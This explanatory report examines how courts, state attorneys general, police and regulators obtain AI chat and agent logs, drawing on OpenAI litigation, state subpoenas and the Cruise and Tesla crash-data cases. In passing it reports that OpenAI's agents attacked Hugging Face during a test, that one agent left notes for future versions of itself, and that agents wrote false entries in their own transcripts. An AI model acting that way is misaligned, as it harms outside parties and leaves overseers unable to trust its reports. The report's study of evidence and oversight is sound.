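Two parts of Rule 37 apply to this dispute. Rule 37(b) lets a court punish a party that disobeys a discovery order. Rule 37(e) covers electronic data that a party should have kept for a lawsuit but lost because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it. It applies only if the data can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order whatever is needed to repair the harm, such as barring the party from relying on the records that survive. Harsher penalties, such as telling the jury to assume that the lost data was unfavourable, require proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

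The publishers asked the court to impose both kinds of penalty by barring OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations for any purpose and instructing the jury that the logs show systematic copying of their articles. The court does not appear to have ruled on this request. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), in early November the whole case was awaiting summary judgment, a decision on whether it needs a trial.

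Rule 37(e) gives limited protection after an agent incident, because a developer can delete logs on a 30-day schedule without violating the rule if it has no reason to expect a lawsuit. In the invoice case, the developer would probably face no penalty for deleting logs before the manufacturer discovered its loss.

### When the developer is not a party

The publishers could use Rule 34 because they had sued OpenAI. If the manufacturer sued only the software firm, the developer would not be a party to the case. The manufacturer could then subpoena the developer under Rule 45, but the court would have to protect the developer from undue burden.

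OpenAI's (2026) instructions to lawyers say it accepts civil subpoenas for user data from two California courts and requires litigants elsewhere to have theirs reissued through a California court. The request has to identify the account by something like an email address, since a name or an IP address may not be enough. OpenAI may also object if the litigant hasn't first tried to get the data from the other side. For users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, the request must go to OpenAI's Irish subsidiary.

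A bigger obstacle is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which bars companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications from revealing their contents. The Act has exceptions for warrants and user consent, among others, but none for civil lawsuits. One court applied it to private messages on Facebook and MySpace. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) predicts that courts will treat chatbot conversations the same way, because chatbot services both transmit and store messages.

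But the article found no reported decision directly addressing the question, and there are decent arguments the other way. The Act lets the recipient of a message consent to its disclosure, and the recipient of a message to a chatbot is arguably the company that runs it. The Act's protection for data held by storage and processing services also applies only if the provider has no right to use the contents for other purposes, so it might not apply to a developer whose terms let it train on customers' chats.

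Agent logs are even harder to classify. The clerk's instruction to pay the bills resembles a message, but a web page the agent fetched, or the reasoning it produced before paying, does not look much like a communication between two people. A court could find that the Act covers only some entries in a decision log.

The Act protects only contents. It lets a provider give private litigants other customer records, which might include the time of each request and the account that made it. These records could help to show whose agent made the payment, but not why it paid.

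The Act could also matter when the developer is the defendant. In 2008 a court refused to make YouTube hand over users' private videos to Viacom, which was suing it for copyright infringement. OpenAI did not invoke the Act in its December 2025 brief, so we can infer little from the order for 20 million logs about how a court would apply the Act.

Litigants usually get around the problem by seeking the records from the account holder. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit*, a court held that the Act did not excuse the city from producing employees' text messages stored by a pager company. The city had a right to obtain the messages, so it had to consent to their release. In a Kansas case, a court made a litigant give the same consent to an email provider. The manufacturer could therefore use Rule 34 to make the software firm export the logs from the firm's account or consent to the developer releasing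 them. The manufacturer needs nobody's permission to retrieve anything in its own account.

An export contains only what the account holder can see, and the software firm may have only a summary or an encrypted copy of the chain of thought. The firm's consent would lift the Act's ban on disclosure by the developer, but the manufacturer would still need a subpoena if the developer declined to help. The developer could also object that its model's reasoning is a trade secret. This route also fails if the account belongs to the attacker, because a forger who used his own AI agent is unlikely to consent, and a court can't order him to until someone finds him.

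### Prompts written by lawyers, and internal investigations

The work product doctrine protects material a party prepared in anticipation of litigation from disclosure, and gives the most protection to lawyers' opinions and strategy. An opponent can sometimes get purely factual material by showing a substantial need for it.

Lawyers' prompts to ChatGPT can be protected from discovery as work product. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, lawyers for a group of authors questioned ChatGPT about their clients' books, and OpenAI asked for all the prompts and outputs. A magistrate judge granted the request, treating them as facts. In August 2024 a district judge reversed that decision because the prompts revealed how the lawyers thought ChatGPT should be questioned. The authors had to produce only the prompts and outputs behind the examples in their complaint.

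In *Concord v. Anthropic*, the music publishers' case, the court at first ruled the same way, and in May 2025 it protected tests the publishers hadn't disclosed. But the publishers later planned to have witnesses testify about an investigation of Claude. In December the court ordered them to produce every prompt and output that the investigators and client witnesses had used in that investigation, including failed attempts. *Your AI Prompts Aren’t ‘Thinking.’* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) quotes the court's explanation that a party supplying the numerator must let the other side discover the denominator. Prompts that lawyers wrote stayed protected if no witness had used them.

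This is a sensible rule for reruns of an agent's task. Suppose the software firm's lawyers replay the forged invoice 500 times and the agent pays it 40 times. If an expert testifies about the 460 refusals, the manufacturer should also get the results of the 40 runs that ended in payment. If the firm never uses the test in court, it can probably withhold all 500 results, although the manufacturer could run its own test if it had access to the same model.

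The log of the original payment has no such protection, because the software made it in the ordinary course of business, and sending it to a lawyer afterwards doesn't change that. Internal investigations may or may not be protected. After a 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, a court ordered it to hand over a report by outside security experts. The bank had hired them through its lawyers, but it would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. A developer that routinely investigates what its agents do wrong could have to hand over its reports for the same reason. In the copyright case, however, the publishers asked for evaluations that OpenAI had made after they sued, and Wang denied the request for the time being.

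Employees may create unprotected records without realising it. Cox and Dabdoub also describe *United States v. Heppner*, in which a fraud defendant used Claude to prepare documents about his case and then sent them to his lawyers. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that the documents were neither privileged nor work product, partly because Claude's privacy policy told users that their inputs weren't confidential. If the clerk at the furniture manufacturer asks a chatbot whether the loss was his fault, the software firm may be able to obtain the answer.

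### Using discovery after an agent incident

An agent case would be easier than the copyright case in some ways. The manufacturer needs the log of only one run, which is small and concerns its own money, so privacy and burden would be weak reasons to refuse. The manufacturer would have more difficulty getting other customers' logs to show that the agent had been fooled before. Most business agents use their models through an API, and at a hearing in May 2025 Wang told the parties to study OpenAI's API logs through classifiers and other information that didn't expose their contents. The 20 million conversations consisted of prompts and answers from ordinary consumer chats, so the orders don't settle whether a court would make OpenAI produce raw chains of thought.

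The manufacturer would also have to sue before it could use any of these powers. Its complaint must contain enough facts to make its claim plausible, and judges sometimes pause discovery while they decide whether to dismiss a case. The Times could gather facts by prompting ChatGPT and attach the answers to its complaint. But someone harmed by an agent may know only that the money is gone, and may need the log before they can explain what the company did wrong.

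There are partial exceptions. A court can allow early discovery, for example to identify an unknown defendant. A separate federal statute lets US courts order a company in their district to produce evidence for a foreign lawsuit, including one the applicant reasonably expects to file. A European manufacturer could try this against a developer in San Francisco, although the judge may refuse and the Stored Communications Act would still apply.

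Even after suing, the manufacturer could wait a long time for the log. Twenty months passed between the publishers' request for chat logs and Stein's decision that they could have the sample. By July 2026 the publishers counted at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings over the evidence, too many to pay for in a case over €200,000. A dispute about one run should move faster, but the developer may delete its copy first. The manufacturer's best first step is to write to every company involved on the day it discovers the loss, identify the run and say that it expects to sue. A likely defendant then has a duty to preserve the log. A company outside the dispute usually has no such duty until it receives a subpoena, which is a reason to consider naming the developer as a defendant from the start.

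An arbitration clause may keep a dispute out of court by sending it to a private arbitrator, and US courts generally enforce such clauses. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have contained one since at least 2023. The arbitrator decides how much evidence the parties must exchange, which is usually less than a court would require. Federal law lets an arbitrator summon people outside the dispute to a hearing and require them to bring documents, but several appeals courts have held that it doesn't let the arbitrator demand documents from them before the hearing. If the manufacturer's contract with the software firm required arbitration, the manufacturer might first see the developer's records at the hearing, with little chance to have an expert study them.

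The clause normally binds only people who agreed to it. A third party harmed by an agent, as Hugging Face was by OpenAI's agents, may therefore find it easier to sue in court than the agent's own customer would.

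## Subpoenas from attorneys general and prosecutors over chatbot deaths and violence

A private plaintiff normally has to sue before demanding documents, but a state attorney general can demand them first and decide later whether to sue. Every US state has a consumer protection law against deceptive business practices, and these laws generally let the attorney general issue subpoenas during an investigation. No victim has to come forward, and an arbitration clause in a customer's contract doesn't stop the state. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency with this kind of power may investigate on mere suspicion, or just to make sure nobody is breaking the law.

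### The 42-state subpoena

On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. OpenAI had confidentially filed to go public about a week earlier, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). The states have not published the subpoena, but the Wall Street Journal saw a copy. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the newspaper's list of subjects: advertising, user engagement, consumer and health data, minors and seniors, deep learning models, company policies, and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

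Individual conversations are not on that list, and OpenAI would probably resist handing them over. Under OpenAI's published policy for government agencies (OpenAI, 2026), a subpoena is enough to obtain a user's name, email address or payment details, but chat content requires a warrant or its equivalent. The policy broadly follows the Stored Communications Act, which also complicates civil lawsuits. The states are therefore more likely to get OpenAI's internal research on sycophancy than a particular user's conversations, unless that user consents.

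A company can ask a judge to cancel or narrow a state's subpoena. This rarely works in New York, where courts presume that the attorney general is acting in good faith and step in only if the material is plainly irrelevant or the search is obviously futile. If the company ignores the subpoena, the attorney general has to ask a court to enforce it. A company has a better chance if it can show that a state is punishing it for what it said. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking Texas's demand for records from Media Matters, a media watchdog, because the demand appeared to be retaliation for the group's reporting.

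OpenAI took a cooperative stance in public, promising to engage "constructively" with the states. The Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general for details the day after the subpoena but had received no replies when it published its story, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (San Mateo Daily Journal, 2026). What OpenAI has produced since then does not appear to be public. States often keep investigative files confidential and may settle without releasing them.

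### Alabama's demand for records of the Hugging Face attack

Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI comes closer to what the victim of an agent incident would want. It followed an August 3 letter in which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues asked OpenAI to preserve everything related to the attack on Hugging Face. They wrote 13 days after OpenAI publicly said its agents were responsible. The letter was only a request, but it warned of court penalties if evidence disappeared. After receiving it, OpenAI could hardly deny a duty to preserve the records.

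On August 20 Alabama went further and issued a subpoena with 16 requests. The state wanted to know whether OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products had violated consumer protection law, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) demands "all Documents" about the intrusion and the testing that led to it, and defines a document as any record, however stored. It doesn't mention decision logs by name, but the definition should cover the agents' raw transcripts, including any that METR's investigators never saw. Alabama also asked for notes that one agent had reportedly left for future versions of itself. OpenAI was running these agents in its own tests, so it would have trouble arguing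 that the transcripts were a customer's private messages.

The terms are also much stricter than those METR accepted. OpenAI may withhold only legally privileged material, and must list each item. It may not withhold material to protect intellectual property, the reason it gave for limiting quotations in METR's report, although it could ask a court for protection. If a document no longer exists, the company must explain who destroyed it, when and why. Someone must also swear that the search was complete and that the documents are genuine. That oath would help show whether OpenAI had left anything out, but a genuine transcript can still contain false entries written by an agent.

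OpenAI would have some decent arguments for narrowing the subpoena. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that none of the requests mentions Alabama's consumers and that the subpoena states no penalty. One request covers every employee who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test. The agents also attacked another company during an internal experiment, which doesn't seem to be a consumer transaction. Alabama could reply that the experiment shows whether OpenAI's public safety claims were true.

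The deadline was September 14. OpenAI had promised to give authorities a technical report after finishing its own review, but there is no public sign of what, if anything, it gave Alabama.

### Chats in the states' lawsuits

States have also begun to sue. Kentucky became the first state to sue a chatbot company when it sued Character.AI in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1.

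The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes ChatGPT's conversations with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, and Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. In one exchange, Ikner asked when the student union was busiest, and ChatGPT told him. Most of these quotations come from complaints that the victims' families had already filed. Florida could therefore present damaging chats without waiting for OpenAI to produce them, but it relied mostly on passages that the families' lawyers had selected. OpenAI had already argued in the Raine case that the excerpts lacked context, and had given the court fuller transcripts under seal.

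Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own state courts, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the complaints share lawyers and large identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, particularly to parents. They also cite the company's admissions about the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Six of the eight had signed the August letter.

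As plaintiffs, these states can now use discovery. They could ask for a sample of chats, as the news publishers did, or for the transcripts behind the agent claims. OpenAI faces similar cases in nine state courts, where one judge can order disclosure that another refuses. Florida has also asked its court to halt OpenAI's model development, according to WFSU News' *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026).

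### Police requests and the Florida State shooting

Criminal investigators can get chat transcripts. After the Florida State shooting, OpenAI found an account it believed belonged to the suspect and "proactively shared this information with law enforcement", according to a spokesperson quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It is unclear from this statement whether OpenAI volunteered the chats or only identified the account. Transcripts later became public through court records, according to WKMG ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026).

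In April 2026, after prosecutors had reviewed Ikner's chats, Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. Under state law, someone who aids or counsels a crime is responsible for it. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), prosecutors demanded policies and training materials on users' threats and on cooperation with police, organisation charts, and the names of everyone working on ChatGPT. Prosecutors already knew what the chatbot had told Ikner, but they needed the company's records to learn what its staff knew and how they were supposed to respond.

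In ordinary cases, OpenAI requires police to identify the account, the records they want and the period covered. A judge can issue a warrant only after finding probable cause that the search will produce evidence of a crime. This takes time, so police can first ask the company to preserve the data for 90 days, with a 90-day extension. OpenAI notifies the user before disclosure unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. It can also release data without a warrant in an emergency if someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

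Such requests have increased quickly. The table combines two half-yearly reports with newer figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. The numbers in brackets show how many requests led to disclosure, a figure the page does not give for 2026.

| Period | Account data, not chats | Chats and files | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
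| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Police requests to OpenAI for chats and files rose elevenfold in a year and a half. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of them in the second half of 2025. Anthropic received only two requests for content in the same six months and provided data for both. Neither company counts requests for agents' logs separately from requests for ordinary chats, so it is unclear how often police have asked for an agent's records.

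### Access to a dead user's chats

A family may have trouble getting chats after a death, especially if it can't open the user's account. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations on his phone, but the estate of Suzanne Adams had more difficulty. In August 2025 her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions that she was conspiring against him. Soelberg had posted videos of some of his chats online, but the complaint says OpenAI refused to give the estate the full history.

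The court does not appear to have published an order on that refusal. Earlier cases about email and social media suggest two obstacles. One is whether anyone can consent on a dead person's behalf. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that the representatives of a man's estate could consent to the release of his emails. But the account in the Adams case belonged to her killer, Soelberg, so that decision would help his estate more than hers.

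The other obstacle is that consent may allow a company to disclose messages without requiring it to. In 2012 a federal court in California refused to make Facebook produce a dead woman's records for her family, but noted that Facebook could choose to release them. Most states have since adopted laws that let an executor get the contents of messages if the user agreed while alive or a court directs disclosure. Soelberg's estate has also sued OpenAI, so the estate can now combine its consent with a discovery request, which OpenAI can't simply decline.

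### Character.AI's chats in bankruptcy

Even a cooperative company may go out of business before it produces its records. Character.AI, which let users talk to chatbots that played fictional characters, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. A bankrupt company normally sells what it can to pay its creditors, and stored chats can be valuable to a buyer. If the company's privacy policy prohibits the transfer of personal data, US law requires that the sale either comply with the policy or get a judge's approval after an independent privacy ombudsman has had a chance to review it.

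These rules protect users' privacy, but they don't ensure that anyone keeps the evidence. Families had sued Character.AI over the deaths of minors, and any logs left out of a sale would stay with a company that has little reason to keep paying for storage. The duty to preserve evidence doesn't end with bankruptcy, but a penalty for deleting it does little to deter a company that has no money to pay. Anyone who needs those chats should ask the bankruptcy judge to order the company to preserve them before it winds down.

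Bankruptcy also changes who can force disclosure, because it automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company. It generally doesn't pause a state's action to enforce its consumer protection laws, so Kentucky could continue its case while a bereaved family's was on hold. Under Bankruptcy Rule 2004, the family could still ask the judge to order the production of documents about the company's conduct and property. The rule is open to creditors and other interested parties, including someone with an unpaid claim over an AI agent's mistake.

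### Using these powers after an agent incident

For the manufacturer that paid a forged €200,000 invoice, the police are probably more useful than an attorney general. Forging an invoice is a crime whether or not an AI agent falls for it. Police could use a warrant to get records from the developer, the software firm and the bank, and from the forger's own AI account if investigators can identify it. The manufacturer would pay no legal fees. But a preservation request would not recover logs the developer had deleted before the manufacturer noticed its loss. If the manufacturer is in Europe, the police there may also need to go through an American or Irish authority.

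A warrant is harder to get when no human meant to do anything wrong. Federal hacking law, for example, requires intentional access. If an AI purchasing agent pays the wrong supplier by mistake, there may be no crime to investigate. Even after the attack on Hugging Face, prosecutors would have to show that a person or company was criminally responsible for what the agents did.

Under consumer protection law, a state can investigate misleading claims about an agent's safety without proving that anyone planned the harm. The law suits cases where a company sold the same unreliable agent to thousands of people. An attorney general is less likely to spend time on one manufacturer's loss, and some state laws mainly protect individuals who buy things for personal use.

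The manufacturer also has no automatic right to see what the state obtains. It may have to wait for a trial or a settlement, and might never see the chain of thought. If it sues the developer, it can ask in discovery for documents the developer has already given to investigators. The developer could still dispute their relevance, but it would have a harder time claiming that it couldn't find them.

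## Crash reports and missing data in the Cruise and Tesla cases

An authority can subpoena records only about incidents it knows about. *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, therefore began requiring companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars without being asked. California already required companies testing such cars on its roads to report collisions, but NHTSA's order applies nationwide. Two crashes show how far outsiders can rely on what a company tells them.

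### Which crashes companies must report

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It binds named companies, including carmakers as well as chipmakers and software suppliers such as Nvidia and Mobileye. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and control speed while a person keeps watch. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system.

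A crash counts if it happened on a public road and the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. The 30-second window means a company can't leave out a crash just because the system handed control back to the driver right before impact.

The company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an air bag went off. For automated driving systems, it also has five days to report a crash if a vehicle had to be towed. It must report less serious crashes involving these systems by the 15th of the following month, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story, even if it hasn't verified the facts. If it later learns material new information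 about certain items, it must file an update.

The order requires companies to complete a form, but not to attach the car's logs. On the form, companies report whether the system was on, how the car was moving before the crash, how bad the alleged injuries were and what data is available. They also write a narrative, and can ask NHTSA to keep parts of it confidential. The reports are meant to help the agency identify crashes that deserve a closer look.

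To investigate further, NHTSA has separate powers under the federal vehicle safety statute. It can inspect and copy a company's records, demand answers under oath, issue subpoenas, and impound a crashed vehicle for up to 72 hours. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. The Justice Department can also sue to make the company answer.

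The reporting system depends heavily on companies reporting accurately. NHTSA acknowledges that in earlier reports some companies misclassified driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse. When several companies are responsible for the same car, only one has to report unless another has materially different information. This saves paperwork, but it often leaves NHTSA without a second account to compare with the first.

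The 2025 version also gave companies more time. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) had required them to report serious crashes within one day and send an update on the tenth day. The law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the new duties as significantly easier. Consumer Reports complained in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the new version did little about underreporting. The reporting duty is due to last until April 2028. In 2026, NHTSA began the paperwork to extend its data collection, and Consumer Reports (2026) filed comments that May, but the order does not appear to have changed since.

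### What Cruise told each agency

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors. The car ran her over and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

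The most detailed account of what followed is a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired to investigate the company's response. Cruise (2024) filed the report with a California regulator. At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer told colleagues about the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company began briefing officials. The company planned to play officials a 45-second video from the car's nine cameras and answer questions, but not to bring up the dragging unprompted.

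| Agency | What Cruise told or showed it on October 3 | First undisputed access to the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A spoken summary without the dragging, and a video that cut out before it | October 3, by upload after the meeting |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless permits | No mention of the dragging. Most Cruise staff recalled playing the full video over a bad connection; officials recalled one that ended when the car first stopped | October 13 |
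| California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services | A phone call that left out the dragging. Cruise's employee said he offered the video; the commission's analyst swore that he didn't | October 19 |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video, perhaps six times | October 3, at the meeting |

At the last of these meetings the video played properly, and an official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. Cruise said yes. Some Cruise employees who were seeing the full video for the first time also noticed the movement. Nobody could later establish what the DMV had seen, because a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive.

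Cruise also had to send NHTSA a written report within a day. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted it, and the colleagues who reviewed the draft did not add the dragging. NHTSA asked on the form for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but the narrative left out what the car did after first stopping. Cruise filed the report about an hour after sending NHTSA the full video. In its ten-day report, Cruise repeated the narrative and told NHTSA there were no updates. Cruise first described the dragging to NHTSA in writing in a recall report on November 2. It added the dragging to its crash report the next day, after General Motors pressed it to.

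### How the omission came out

The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, which the law firm JNY Law identifies as NHTSA. On October 10 the DMV asked for footage from all nine cameras, starting a minute before the impact and ending when police told Cruise to disable the car. Three days later Cruise showed the DMV footage from six cameras, without the angles that best captured the dragging. Officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video the same day.

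The California Public Utilities Commission requested video from Cruise on October 5. Its staff learned on October 11 that the DMV was also trying to get a longer recording, according to the commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). Cruise sent the commission the full video on October 19, the last day allowed.

The agencies caught the omission by talking to each other and asking for original footage, though they all still got their video from Cruise. METR's investigators used a similar check at OpenAI, comparing the agents' transcripts with the agents' message board.

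Four authorities then took action:

- The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, citing both the car's behaviour and the failure to disclose it. Cruise then paused driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles.
- The utilities commission imposed a penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise had first offered $75,000.
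- NHTSA obtained $1.5 million in September 2024. NHTSA's *Consent Order* also required at least two years of extra reporting on Cruise's operations and safety. In reviewing its earlier crash reports, Cruise had found four more that lacked necessary details.
- Federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024 for providing a false record. Under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, they can pursue the charge if Cruise breaks its terms.

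The payments total about $2.1 million, which is little for a company owned by General Motors. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more because it could no longer run its main business in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. A regulator would have less leverage over the developer of a purchasing agent, because such agents generally need no permit.

The criminal case also shows that giving a regulator the evidence doesn't excuse an incomplete report. NHTSA already had the video when Cruise filed its first report, but the form included a specific question about what happened after the crash. A form for AI agents could include a similar question about what the agent did after its first error, which would make it harder to leave out, for example, three further payments.

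### The company's own investigation

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's staff meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and hostility toward regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

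Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its parent, General Motors, and that the law firm's report contained almost nothing about dealings between the two companies. The firm had unlimited access to Cruise's documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. The report is still useful, partly because it contains facts that embarrassed its client. Two people told the firm that, after the DMV meeting, an employee had expressed relief that officials hadn't noticed the dragging.

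The report was marked as privileged, so an ordinary plaintiff might have had to litigate to get it. When Cruise wanted to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission, the commission told it to attach the report to its request for approval of the settlement. A regulator deciding on a penalty can therefore sometimes get an internal investigation report without overcoming the privilege in court.

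The police had an even better opportunity on the night of the crash, when they could have impounded the car, but they let Cruise take it back to its own facilities and followed it there. In exchange, they got a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. Impounding the car might not have let them read its data, but Cruise would not have been the only party able to try.

### The data in Tesla's wrecked car

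*Benavides v. Tesla* shows what outsiders can do when they have the hardware. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

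The crash happened two years before NHTSA's order, so Tesla did not have to report it. The police and the victims' lawyers had to get the data themselves. Within minutes of the crash, the car had packaged video and sensor data from the moments around the impact, sent the file to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy.

A Florida Highway Patrol investigator relied on Tesla both to choose the records and to read the computers from the wreck. He later testified that he had asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena. The lawyer told him to write a letter instead and advised him on what to put in it. The data Tesla then supplied did not include the crash file. When he took the computers to a Tesla service centre, a technician told him that the data was corrupted.

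Benavides's family and Angulo sued, and Tesla told them it didn't have the file. But the plaintiffs had access to the Autopilot computer from the wreck. Deleting a file often removes only its entry in the computer's index, and the contents stay on the chip until something overwrites them. The plaintiffs' forensic team copied the memory, and a hacker the plaintiffs had hired found the missing data in it, The Washington Post reported in August 2025. Tesla then found a copy on its own servers. Its lawyer told the newspaper that the company had believed it didn't have the data, and that the data helped its case.

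Tesla may have made an honest mistake, since a large company may not know everything it stores. Either way, if the plaintiffs had been unable to examine the computer, they would probably have gone to trial without the file, and a judge would have had little reason to doubt Tesla's answer.

On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla had argued that McGee was entirely at fault because he was distracted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). The award consisted of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). No one can know how much the missing data influenced the jurors, who also heard a great deal about how Tesla marketed Autopilot. Value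 the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that trust in the company came up several times at the trial.

In February 2026 the judge denied Tesla's request to throw out the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On July 9 several outside groups filed briefs supporting the company, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which litigates for free-market causes. The attorneys general of all three states also supported Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety five weeks earlier.

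The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August, and no decision appears to have followed. The business lobby's objections concern the limits of product liability and the size of the punitive award. If Tesla wins on those grounds, the plaintiffs could lose their damages, but the case would still show that an outsider can recover a record from the device that made it.

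### What replaces the car's computer for an AI agent

Police can take a crashed car's computer from the scene. The AI purchasing agent that paid a forged €200,000 invoice ran mostly in a data centre, where there is probably no single equivalent machine to seize. The developer's chips serve many customers at once and hold a request in working memory only while processing it, and different steps of one run may use different machines. Any lasting logs are stored separately, typically encrypted and mixed with other customers' data.

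Police with a warrant could seize some of those drives, but they would also take strangers' data and might be unable to read any of what they seized. They would normally ask the developer to find and export the right records instead. They would then have to trust the developer's search, much as the Florida investigator had to trust Tesla's.

The best substitute is a copy on someone else's computer, such as the software firm's or the bank's. If the agent controlled the clerk's computer, screenshots and downloaded files may still be on that machine. The manufacturer could have an expert copy the disk on the day it discovered the loss, without asking anyone's permission. Hugging Face similarly reconstructed the OpenAI agents' attack partly from its own records.

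These copies usually reveal least about the agent's reasoning, which the software firm may hold only in encrypted form. The firm would then be worse off than the Tesla plaintiffs, because a forensic expert can recover deleted data from a chip but can't realistically break modern encryption. The firm might need a court to order the developer to decrypt the reasoning.

A company that runs an agent on its own hardware, using a model with downloadable weights, is most like the owner of a crashed car. The complete decision log, including the chain of thought if the software saved it, could be on a machine that police can seize. But the injured person may not control that machine. If the company's agent defamed a supplier by email, for example, the supplier would have to get the log from the company, which would have a reason to delete it.

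Developers could also make their logs easier to check without handing over any hardware. When a run ends, the developer could give the customer a hash, a short code calculated from the log that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the log. The customer would keep the hash and learn nothing about the log's contents. If the developer later produced the log in court, an expert could recalculate the hash and see whether it matched.

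A hash can't reveal false entries that an agent wrote during the run, as some of OpenAI's agents did, and it can't restore a log that the developer has deleted. But a hash signed by the developer would be good evidence that the log once existed, which would make it hard for the developer to claim in court that it had never kept one.

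## Accident boards in the Uber crash and the Microsoft email intrusion

The agencies that questioned Cruise could also fine it or suspend its permits, so its staff had a reason to tell them as little as possible. An accident board works out why an accident happened and recommends ways to prevent another, but it can't punish anyone. The best-known American example is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates plane crashes and some accidents on roads, railways, ships and pipelines. The NTSB can force a company to hand over records.

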